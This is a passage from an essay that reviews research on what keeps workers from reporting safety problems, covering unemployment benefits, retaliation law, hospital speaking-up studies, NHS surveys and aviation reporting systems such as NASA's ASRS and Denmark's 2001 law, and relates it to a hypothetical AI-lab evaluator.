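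Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effects were concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely. This is consistent with fear of retaliation having held complaints back, although such firms may also have more hazards to complain about.

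Complaints to a regulator are a form of whistleblowing, so the study doesn't show whether better benefits make people more willing to tell their own manager. Some of the extra complaints may have come from workers who had already told a manager without result. Other things may also change when benefits rise, such as public attention to workers' rights.

By contrast, North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits in July 2013, when its unemployment fund was nearly insolvent. The state reduced the maximum weekly payment from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. Together, these cuts halved the maximum total a person could receive from the state, from about $14,000 to $7,000. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) examined what happened after the cuts to sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission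 (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. In anonymous surveys, at least one US worker in 28 reports having been sexually harassed at work in the past year, but only about one in 11,000 files a charge.

Since nobody can count unfiled charges, Dahl and Knepper looked at the strength of the filed ones. They reasoned that when losing a job becomes more costly, people with milder or less clear cases give up first, so a larger share of the remaining charges should have merit. The EEOC treats a charge as having merit if the employer settles, if the worker withdraws it after receiving some benefit, or if investigators find reasonable cause. The share of charges with merit in North Carolina had been 21%, and after the cut it rose by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states. Dahl and Knepper estimate that the cut deterred about 307 charges, compared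 with 778 that workers did file.

They found a similar but much smaller effect in national data from 2000 to 2016. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the share of charges with merit by 0.5% to 0.7%, for example from 27% to about 27.2%. The effect was larger in workplaces where more of the managers were men. Most of the people who filed charges were women, so this fits the idea that they are most afraid to file when the people they might accuse have power over their jobs.

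The weak point of this argument is that charges in North Carolina did not noticeably fall relative to the other Southern states. Dahl and Knepper argue that charges need not fall, because managers allow more harassment when they expect fewer victims to report it, and a smaller share of a larger number of incidents can produce about as many charges. As evidence of unreported harassment, they note that Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose with unemployment during the Great Recession while charges hardly changed. But some of those searches may have come from people who were merely curious. And if harassment became more serious for some other reason, the share of charges with merit would rise even if nobody had become more reluctant to report.

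### Restricting the employer's power to dismiss

Since 1970, US workers have had a legal right to complain about hazards to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. But an employer who retaliates against such a complaint pays no fine, according to Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*. They cite a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10% of OSHA's inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation, and a later survey in which 20% of workers feared they could lose their jobs if they claimed compensation for an injury.

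State courts gradually created the public policy exception to at-will employment, which forbids employers to dismiss someone for acting in line with established public policy. It first covered acts such as serving on a jury, and courts extended it to workers' compensation claims in 1973 and to whistleblowing in 1981. A dismissed worker could sue for lost pay and for punitive damages, which can be large. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990.

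Johnson and colleagues compared changes in injury rates in states that adopted the exception with changes in states that had not yet adopted it. The timing of adoption was partly accidental because judges had to wait for a suitable case. After adoption, injury rates fell by 11% to 13%. The fall was clear by the following year and lasted at least five years. Two separate measures gave similar results: OSHA inspections after a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, and counts of deaths at work. Deaths outside work did not change, so a general improvement in safety in the adopting states is an unlikely explanation. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the exception accounts for about 14% of the fall in the rate of fatal workplace injuries between 1980 and 1994.

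Serious injuries are a sensible measure here because a law that makes people more willing to report could raise the number of recorded minor injuries even as workplaces become safer. But the study did not count reports, so it can't show directly that workers spoke up more. Such a law could also improve safety without increasing reports, because an employer that knows it can no longer silence complaints may repair a machine before anybody complains.

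Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence that employers did make such improvements. At workplaces outside construction that OSHA had chosen for routine inspections, the combined seriousness of safety violations fell by 13.5% after a state adopted the exception, although in their simpler analyses the fall was much smaller or could not be distinguished from chance. Injuries also fell more at unionised workplaces, where workers get help with complaints and claims. But the exception protected workers who claimed compensation as well as those who reported hazards. Claims can raise an employer's insurance premiums, so companies may have made work safer mainly to avoid claims, rather than in response to warnings from staff. Johnson and colleagues could not fully separate these effects.

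Laws passed by state legislatures had less effect than the courts' exception. Whistleblower statutes were associated with about 8% fewer injuries in the simplest analysis, but the estimate varied with the method, and there was no such effect in the data on deaths. Statutes against dismissing people for compensation claims had no detectable effect. Both kinds of statute usually carried smaller penalties than the exception, and statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more. A right to report apparently did little to improve safety when employers faced only small penalties for violating it.

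In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson examined a US programme to find and deport immigrants. According to Dahl and Knepper, they found that the programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about working conditions, and that injury rates then rose. The workers presumably feared deportation as well as dismissal, so fear of dismissal alone would probably have a smaller effect. But the study connects a drop in complaints with a later rise in injuries, a step that Johnson, Schwab and Koval had to infer.

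Protection may also have more effect on people who could easily find another job. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and others, studied state laws against lawsuits that companies or individuals bring to silence critics. Among sites belonging to the same firm, injuries fell at those in states that adopted such laws relative to those elsewhere. The reductions were larger in industries where workers change jobs more often. This result and the studies of unemployment benefits, in which people reported more when losing a job cost them less, suggest that protection is useful even when workers have good alternatives. Hirschman's theory allowed that such workers might leave instead of complaining, which would have made protection least useful in those industries. None of these studies counted the workers who noticed a hazard and took a job elsewhere without reporting it.

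### From a worker's own injury to a flaw in a product

The strongest evidence for premise 2 is that people complain less when they would lose more by being dismissed. The evidence that a general sense of insecurity silences people is weaker, since it comes mainly from questionnaires and from Austrian data in which the effect was small. The studies of benefits and dismissal law therefore apply more to an AI researcher who would lose millions of dollars in shares if her employer dismissed her than to one who thinks the whole industry may shrink.

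Most of the reports in these studies concerned the worker's own injury or the hazards around him. A worker who reports a crushed finger can get medical treatment, sick pay and perhaps a guard on the machine. The evaluator who found the old checkpoint would get none of these, since her report might protect only strangers who will use the model. With less to gain, she might be kept from reporting by a level of fear that would not stop an injured worker. But reporting might also do less harm to her reputation. An accident report may mark a worker as accident-prone, which is why the firm in the Austrian model dismisses him. Finding a flaw in a test is the evaluator's job, and a sensible manager might think better of her for it.

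The harassment study resembles her situation in one way, because the person who files a charge accuses somebody else, often a manager, but the harm still falls on the person who complains. The size of these effects is also a poor guide to AI labs, because losing $7,000 in benefits could decide whether a warehouse worker reports a problem but would hardly concern an evaluator on a high salary.

Fear of dismissal was only one of the obstacles these workers faced. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or are unsure whether the regulator would investigate a tip. Unemployment benefits solve neither problem, and they do not help someone who mainly worries about what her colleagues will think, which is a common reason for silence among nurses and doctors.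 Their situation is also closer to the evaluator's because their silence usually endangers a patient rather than themselves.

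## Speaking up in hospitals

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a group of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She compared the quality of each nursing unit's teamwork with its error rate, expecting well-run units to make fewer mistakes. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports instead that, across eight units, the researchers detected more errors where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit.

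Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She suspected that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. The units treated mistakes differently. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the stricter units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse who had made an error said she was treated like a naughty two-year-old. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

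Suppose the nurses in one hospital unit make 20 errors a month and report half of them, while those in another make 30 and report a fifth. The first unit files ten reports and the second files six, so a hospital that judged safety by the number of reports would wrongly rate the second unit as safer. If the second unit's reports then rose to 12, its nurses might be making twice as many errors or reporting twice as large a share of them. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that 50% to 96% of patient safety incidents in the United States go unreported. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from 200 to 2,500 incidents.

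Eight units are too few to show why their counts differed. A well-regarded unit might also take sicker patients, who need more drugs, giving nurses more chances to make mistakes. One way to avoid this problem is to measure a harm that can be detected without a report, as the economists did with deaths at work. *The Correlation Between Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Safety* (2021) includes infections that newborns caught in intensive care, which doctors can detect from symptoms and tests. Units whose staff rated teamwork higher had fewer infections (a correlation of 0.39), as did units with higher ratings for safety climate (0.29). But with nine measures of care to compare with these two ratings, about one correlation as convincing as the weaker of these would be expected by chance. Staff may also rate their unit highly because its patients do well.

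### Psychological safety and rank

Edmondson later called the atmosphere in the more open units psychological safety, and she measured it in her 1999 study of manufacturing teams. Teams that felt safer did more to learn from their work, and she found that this learning accounted for the link between psychological safety and good performance. Three publications teams with the same design and resources scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 out of 7 for psychological safety. A member of the lowest-scoring team said its leader did not want to know when things went badly. Edmondson acknowledged that a survey of one company at one time can't show what caused what. Success may have made some teams relaxed about mistakes. She also could not fully separate psychological safety from trust.

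Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, adapted four of the questions for staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units (NICUs) in the United States and Canada. Staff rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues." Another statement was about feeling comfortable asking each other the right way to do something. Neither mentions losing a job, and a nurse could agree with both while believing that complaining to the hospital's management would end her career there.

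In all, 1,440 people replied, 46% of those invited. Doctors felt safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists, who rank below them. The overall correlation between rank and psychological safety was only 0.15, so some nurses must have felt safer than some doctors. The gap was smaller in units where the doctors in charge were more "inclusive", which Nembhard and Edmondson defined as inviting and valuing contributions from others. They measured this using the nurses' and therapists' ratings, reasoning that doctors might rate themselves as inclusive when others would not.

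Staff who felt safer were also more involved in projects to improve care (a correlation of 0.48), but staff reported both on the same questionnaire. All the units had already joined a programme for improving care, so they may have been more open than most. The people most afraid to speak may have been among the 54% who did not reply.

Nembhard and Edmondson give a public reprimand and assignment to a bad shift as examples of repercussions, and a doctor can arrange either without dismissing anyone. They also cite an analysis of malpractice cases in which nurses had withheld information that doctors needed for diagnosis and treatment, and doctors had ignored important information that nurses did give them. Premise 3 of the main argument is that missing reports would have been worth having, which requires somebody to act on them. The withheld information supports this premise, but the doctors'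 failure to heed what nurses told them counts against it.

### Who objects to a planned mistake

Questionnaires rely on people's own accounts of their behavior, so researchers also observe them in staged operations or emergencies in which a senior clinician makes a mistake on purpose. Everyone in the experiment faces the same mistake, so the share who object doesn't depend on how often mistakes happen.

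For *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. The students then assisted at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen 28 of them with phrases such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with phrases such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told each student to cut without burning first. Of the encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 (30%) of the discouraged students.

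Because students were randomly assigned to hear one set of phrases or the other, and the surgeon otherwise behaved identically, the phrases very probably caused the difference. The reason for their effect is less clear. A surgeon who asks for opinions seems more likely to listen and less likely to be annoyed, so the encouragement could have raised q or lowered S in the earlier inequality. The experiment also had no group that heard neither script, so it does not show whether the encouragement made students bolder than usual, the discouragement silenced students who would normally have spoken, or both. The surgeon's discouraging words included no threat to anyone's career.

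In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) tested 59 trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists at a Canadian college. Each student helped a doctor, played by an actor, to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. As the patient's oxygen level fell, the doctor kept trying and brushed off questions. He also had a prepared reply saying that he was ultimately responsible for what happened. Of the 59 students, 38 (64%) challenged him directly, for example by telling him to stop.

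Violato and colleagues judged from the videos that every student realised the patient was at risk. On average, the 21 who never challenged the doctor asked or suggested something four times and read out the oxygen level five times. One student told the doctor that a reading of 74% was "a little low". These students were not silent in the strict sense, because they raised the problem with somebody who could act on it, but they did so too gently to stop him from carrying on.

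In about half of the simulations, Violato and colleagues had an actress play the patient's distraught sister, expecting this stressful distraction to make students more obedient. But 17 of 20 respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor when the sister was there, compared with 6 of 20 when she was not. Her distress may have reminded them what was at stake. This doesn't show that worry about layoffs would have the same effect, because that worry, unlike the sister, would draw attention away from the patient.

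Nobody in these experiments could lose a job or harm a patient. Students may be less willing to speak up when no real patient is at risk, but more willing when they have no real supervisor to fear afterwards. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what happens in hospitals, but they show that many people will let a visible mistake continue even when nobody has threatened to dismiss them.

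### What staff say stops them

Archer and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published between 1980 and May 2014, of why healthcare staff do or do not file incident reports. They counted 748 mentions of factors that discouraged reporting. The table shows the three largest groups of these factors and the main fears within the first.

| Obstacle to reporting | Mentions out of 748 |
|---|---|
| Fear of adverse consequences, all kinds | 161 |
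| Fear in general, with no particular consequence | 51 |
| Fear of litigation | 30 |
| Fear of blame | 24 |
| Fear of being judged | 22 |
| Fear of damaging relationships with colleagues, patients or the public | 12 |
| Fear of harm to one's career, including job loss | 10 |
| The reporting process, such as long or complicated forms | 110 |
| The nature of the incident, such as how much harm it did | 92 |

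Fear was the most common obstacle, but only 10 of the 161 mentions of fear were about harm to a career, and some of those 10 involved setbacks less serious than losing a job. The time it takes to fill in a report came up more often than career harm, with 29 mentions.

These are counts of mentions, so they don't measure how many people hold a fear or how strongly it affects them. One article could contribute several mentions. Most of the studies used questionnaires, which would seldom have picked up a fear of dismissal unless they listed it as an answer. Some people the review lists as afraid in general, or afraid of blame, may have feared for their jobs, because blame can lead to dismissal. Staff who file incident reports are often describing their own errors, which helps explain the fear of litigation. They have less reason to expect a lawsuit when they object to a colleague's error, though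 more reason to expect conflict with that colleague.

Surveys about speaking up to a colleague give more weight to relationships and futility. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, 38% of staff chose ineffectiveness as a barrier, 26% the presence of patients, and 25% the unpredictable reaction of the person causing the concern. Nurses and therapists cited ineffectiveness more often than doctors did, which suggests that low rank makes people feel ignored as well as afraid. In *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, a survey of 314 people, the most common barrier was fear of a negative reaction, which 41% chose. Neither ineffectiveness nor fear of a negative reaction has much to do with the employer. A nurse can expect a consultant to snap at her for speaking up without expecting the hospital to dismiss her.

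Some people stay quiet out of consideration for others. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer staff, 20 interviewees said they stayed quiet mainly to avoid exposing or humiliating the person at fault in front of colleagues or patients. In a 2024 simulation, *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, the reason participants most often gave for challenging weakly or not at all was that the patient was conscious and could hear. Guaranteeing people's jobs would not help with either problem, but letting them raise concerns in private might.

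The most recent large survey also suggests that many staff doubt speaking up will lead to action. More than 750,000 employees of England's National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals and ambulances, answered the NHS Staff Survey (2026) in the autumn of 2025, about half of those invited. While 71.1% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. When asked about concerns of any kind, 60.3% felt safe to speak up and 47.6% expected action. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, notes that more than 200,000 respondents could not say they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. This number includes people with no firm view, and the question does not specify what they would feel insecure about, so a nurse who fears an argument with a surgeon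 and a nurse who expects to lose her job could give the same answer.

### Staff without secure work

Many hospitals in England keep a "bank", a list of people they can call on for single shifts. Some of these people are bank-only workers, who have no other contract with the hospital and work on casual or zero-hours terms. Hospitals don't need to dismiss them, because they can stop offering them shifts. In the separate NHS Staff Survey for bank-only workers in 2025, their answers about feeling safe to speak up were very similar to those of employees with regular contracts. If insecure work silenced people by itself, bank-only workers should have felt much less safe.

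| Share who agreed, 2025 | Regular staff | Bank-only workers |
|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| I am confident my organisation would address what I raised | 47.6% | 51.8% |

The technical guide to the NHS Staff Survey advises caution in comparing the two groups, because the questions, methods and kinds of staff differ. A zero-hours contract is also a poor measure of insecurity, because some bank workers may prefer casual work or have another job to fall back on. Only 17% of the bank workers invited replied, according to Picker, a health research charity. The survey also went only to people the hospital had paid within the previous six months, so by September the list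 would have excluded the clearest case of retaliation, a nurse who complained in January and got no further shifts.

The National Guardian's Office's *Temporary Workers, Permanent Voices* (2026) gives a bleaker account. The office, which promotes speaking up in the NHS, surveyed temporary workers in 2025 and also held interviews and focus groups. It received 536 usable survey replies, mostly from nurses, midwives and care assistants. Almost half had wanted to speak up but felt unable to. The figure was 43.8% among White British workers and 54.7% among workers of other ethnicities. Six in ten respondents thought temporary staff had no voice in the NHS.

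Fear of losing work was one reason workers did not raise concerns. Isabella Tetteh, who managed the review and once worked as an agency radiographer, writes that a temporary worker may ask, "Will raising this affect future shifts?" Workers also worried about money during investigations. The review recommends that hospitals document decisions to withdraw a worker's assignments and check shift records for signs of punishment.

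Fear of losing shifts was only one of the reasons bank workers gave for not speaking up. Others were futility, distrust of the process and lack of access to reporting systems. A temporary worker who arrives on an unfamiliar ward without a computer login may not know how to report anything. Bullying and racism may also discourage her, but they would do so in a permanent job too. The survey did not include permanent staff for comparison, and people who had been unable to speak up may have been more likely to answer it. Almost half had held back at least once, but most bank workers could still say that they generally feel safe, since one bad experience is enough to count.

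The evidence that job insecurity itself keeps clinical staff from speaking up is therefore thin. A better study would compare nurses who do the same work on the same wards, some of whom expect to lose their jobs, and record how often each objects to the same kind of mistake.

Doctors in training have a different reason to be careful, because they depend on senior doctors to complete their programme. In *Facing hierarchy*, obstetrics residents took part in a simulation where a supervising doctor endorsed a wrong decision. One resident said afterwards, "I did not challenge", explaining that the supervisor was a staff doctor and "I'm in a training program". The resident may have feared a bad assessment or thought that trainees ought to defer. Another gave the second kind of reason, saying that supervisors have clinical experience behind their decisions. The participants felt the hierarchy even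 though the supervisor was played by a more senior resident they knew.

### Training and the NHS guardians

Hospitals have often responded to silence by training junior staff to speak up. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five institutions in Boston. A random half took the workshop before a simulated operation and the rest took it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave the participant a reason to speak up. The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three cases. When the anaesthesiologists discussed what had held them back, they most often mentioned uncertainty about the problem, and expected repercussions were also among the five most frequent answers.

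People reasonably hesitate to speak up when they are unsure, and an hour of training in how to phrase an objection does little to make them surer. The evaluator in the invented case is similarly unsure about the old checkpoint.

Other training has had mixed results. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that teaching improved how residents spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. Residents may have had more to learn than experienced anaesthesiologists. Violato and colleagues asked half of their students to write beforehand about how obedience can harm patients and what they would do to prevent it. The writing had no effect on whether they challenged the doctor. All the students had practised speaking up with an instructor about two weeks before they were recruited, but a third of them still did not challenge the doctor directly.

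All of these results come from simulations, so they don't measure effects on patients. The surgeon's script changed behaviour far more than the workshop did, but the experiments are not directly comparable because one tested medical students and the other specialists. Training senior clinicians to ask for objections may be more effective than training everyone else to raise them.

In 2015 Sir Robert Francis's Freedom to Speak Up Review found that NHS culture in England did not always encourage staff to raise concerns, and that this affected patients as well as workers. The government responded by creating the National Guardian's Office and Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whom staff can approach about anything that affects safe care. There are now more than 1,400 guardians in NHS and independent organisations. A government-commissioned review in 2025 recommended moving the national office's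 functions elsewhere, and the office was due to close by the end of June 2026, but the guardians are to stay.

Staff do not feel safer speaking up than they did a few years ago. In the NHS Staff Survey, the share who would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice fell from 75.2% in 2021 to 71.1% in 2025, and the share who expected their organisation to act on such a concern fell from 59.5% to 55.5%. This is disappointing for a system that had been running for several years, though staff might have felt even less safe without it. The share who would be happy with the standard of care for a friend or relative also fell over the period, from 67.7% to 62.8%, so other things in the NHS may also have lowered staff confidence.

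Following each concern would be a better test of whether guardians help than counting the cases they receive, because a rise in cases could mean more danger or more trust in the guardian, as with Edmondson's error counts. Researchers could record whether the hospital changed anything, whether the same danger returned, and what happened to the person who spoke up.

About half of the temporary workers in the National Guardian's Office's survey knew what a guardian was, and only 23 had approached one. Their accounts were mixed. Many found the guardian helpful but thought senior leaders gave guardians too little support to achieve more. Workers who had not approached a guardian often doubted that one would be impartial or would keep their name from the people they were complaining about.

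## Safety reporting in aviation

Temporary NHS staff often doubted that a guardian would keep their names secret. US aviation dealt with a similar distrust in the 1970s by sending safety reports to an agency with no power over the people who filed them.

The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which flew into a mountaintop on 1 December 1974 while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots about it, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

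### How NASA handles a report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, has run it since 1976. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA as explaining that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting and using the system.

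Suppose a first officer, the pilot second in command, enters the wrong altitude, and her aircraft flies too low until a controller notices. She can report the event to NASA online or by post, using a form with a separate strip for her name and contact details. Anyone else who sees a safety problem can also file a report, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA staff process her report. They screen it and may use the strip to contact her with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it to her without keeping a copy. They also delete any other details that could identify her or the people she mentions, so the report becomes anonymous. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of the program.

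If the report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA can alert an organisation with the authority to fix it, and that organisation decides whether to act. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and five about aircraft or their equipment. It also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, so that pilots at other airlines can learn about hazards like the one at Dulles.

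NASA does not protect people who report accidents or crimes. It leaves their names on the reports it passes on. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and crime reports go to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. These figures don't show what share of events people report, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Companies can also forward copies of reports from their own systems to NASA, so the figures don't show how many reports employers never saw.

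### Protection from the regulator but not from the airline

The FAA promises not to use a report to NASA as evidence against anyone, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. But it may learn about the first officer's altitude error from the controller. It can then find that she broke the rules, but will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- Her violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
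- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days.

The stamped strip is her proof that she filed a report. Reporting takes her little effort, and it protects her licence if somebody else reports the error. In the earlier inequality, a report could only add to a person's risk, but here it can reduce that risk.

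This protection covers only the regulator's penalties. The FAA's rules for the system do not prevent her airline from dismissing her over the altitude error. The airline would not learn her name from NASA, but it could hear about the error from the captain or the controller. The volume of reports is therefore weak evidence about job insecurity. It shows that many people will report when the regulator has promised not to use the report against them and the receiver hides their names. It does not show what they would do if their employer could see who had written the report.

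### Programmes that include the employer

Many US aviation companies run a second kind of system, an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the employer sees the report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), each report is reviewed by a committee of a company manager, an FAA inspector and an employee representative, usually from the employees' union if they have one. The three look for a decision they can all accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they can't agree on a report of an apparent violation, the inspector decides whether to accept the report.

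If the committee accepts the first officer's report, the FAA takes no action against her. The committee may ask her to do some training, and can exclude the report if she refuses. The airline may not use the report, or anything she says in the committee's interview, to discipline her. This holds even if the committee rejects the report, unless the event appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. The airline can still discipline her based on information it obtains independently.

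The programme protects an employee who reports a safety problem by restricting what the airline may do with her report, while NASA protects her by hiding who wrote it. The restriction protects her less well against informal punishment. The company's programme manager receives the report and may remove her name before the committee sees it, but some people at the airline will still know she wrote it. If one of them gave her an unpleasant schedule a few months later, she would find it hard to prove why.

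The programme also addresses reluctance to implicate colleagues and doubt that reporting will change anything. When a report implicates a colleague who has not reported the event, the committee can invite that colleague to file a report and receive the same protection. This should make reporting less damaging to friendships. The committee can also recommend that the company make changes. The company may refuse, but the programme must record the reason. The FAA advises companies to tell staff what has changed as a result of their reports, because visible results build trust.

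Companies join ASAP voluntarily, and the airline, the union or the FAA can withdraw at any time. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation counted 1,072 reports from 292 participants in the first half of 2025 (*ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025). The monthly total fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the foundation suggests that winter weather, better safety or lower participation could explain the decline. Edmondson's count of medication errors was ambiguous in the same way.

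### Denmark before and after 2001

In the late 1990s, Danish pilots who filed safety reports had no guarantee that their reports would be kept from the press or prosecutors. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by an official of the regulator (Christensen, 2007). By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

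According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), Danish air traffic controllers were also not reporting occasions when aircraft came too close together, because they feared sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on national television. Parliament heard from the industry and unanimously changed the law in 2001.

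The new law made reporting compulsory, and people who fail to report an incident can be fined. In return, anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined by their employer for it. This immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, supervisors put reports in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. Investigators give management a name only if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or a lack of competence. A controller can still lose her certification after a report if she is no longer competent, although Naviair says the purpose is never to punish.

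Reports then rose sharply. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, states that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Denmark's official paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records 3,617 reports from all of aviation in 2002, of which about 24%, or nearly 870, concerned air traffic. The regulator was still receiving an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

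The rise from 15 to 980 reports exaggerates how much more willing controllers became to report the same events. Reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned less serious events, such as equipment faults and small departures from procedure, which the regulator had now told controllers to report.

Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, but the official paper does not give the comparison year, and reporting may still have been low then, after the forced disclosure. As a hypothetical illustration, if pilots had filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, a 75% rise from the 1998 level would bring the total to only about 88.

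Several other things changed along with the immunity. Controllers could now be fined for not reporting, so some may have reported out of fear. Naviair also set up a department with six investigators, held briefings for all its controllers, let them report by computer and told them what each investigation found. Any of these changes could have increased reporting, and the Danish figures don't show how much each one did.

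The fall after 1997 is better evidence about fear, because the main change then was that outsiders could read the reports. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta aircraft abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reports in Flight International that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, linked the prosecution to a 50% fall in reporting. This is a chilling effect, a fall in reporting by people who were not punished but saw what happened to somebody else. In both countries, however, people feared publicity or the courts at least as much as their employer.

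The Danish reports showed that aircraft were often entering runways without permission, and the regulator began a safety campaign in 2002. Analysis of the reports traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen describes a gradual improvement in the following years. This supports premise 3, that missing reports would have been worth having, although the improvement is itself measured in reports.

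### Just culture and a deliberate shortcut

The Danish law and the American programmes are examples of just culture, in which people are not punished for honest errors but can be for recklessness or deliberate violations. The psychologist James Reason defined it more broadly, as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to give safety information but also know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

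Reason preferred this to a "no-blame" culture, which he thought ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, he estimated that aviation organisations judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable. If so, most people could report without fear of punishment. But a pilot deciding whether to report has to guess whether her own actions will be judged culpable, which is difficult in borderline cases.

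In an invented example, a captain whose flight is late skips a required check of the wing flaps, as many pilots at his airline do when they are in a hurry. During taxiing, the first officer notices that the flaps are in the wrong position and corrects them. The captain means no harm and has no reason to think he is taking an unusual risk, but he knows that the rules require the check.

The FAA defines reckless conduct as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it, and the captain could argue that his behaviour was neither. That argument would not help him in a US airline programme, which also excludes intentional conduct, meaning anything a person does knowing it is prohibited. The only exception is in-flight emergencies. The airline still could not use his report to discipline him, but the FAA could use the basic facts of the event to open its own investigation.

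He would probably fare no better with a report to NASA, because the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a US appeals court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice, such as choosing not to look at the altimeter rather than misreading it. Rotor & Wing International, a trade magazine, later wrote that this case had been the "gold standard" until recently, which implies that it no longer settles the matter. The law firm Shackelford describes a ruling in which the NTSB agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but still refused the waiver because it was not inadvertent either.

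New Zealand's regulator uses a safety report in a law enforcement investigation only if the conduct was at least reckless, which would give the captain a better chance. It deliberately avoids punishing mere negligence. But New Zealand's aviation law also made carelessness an offence, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report.

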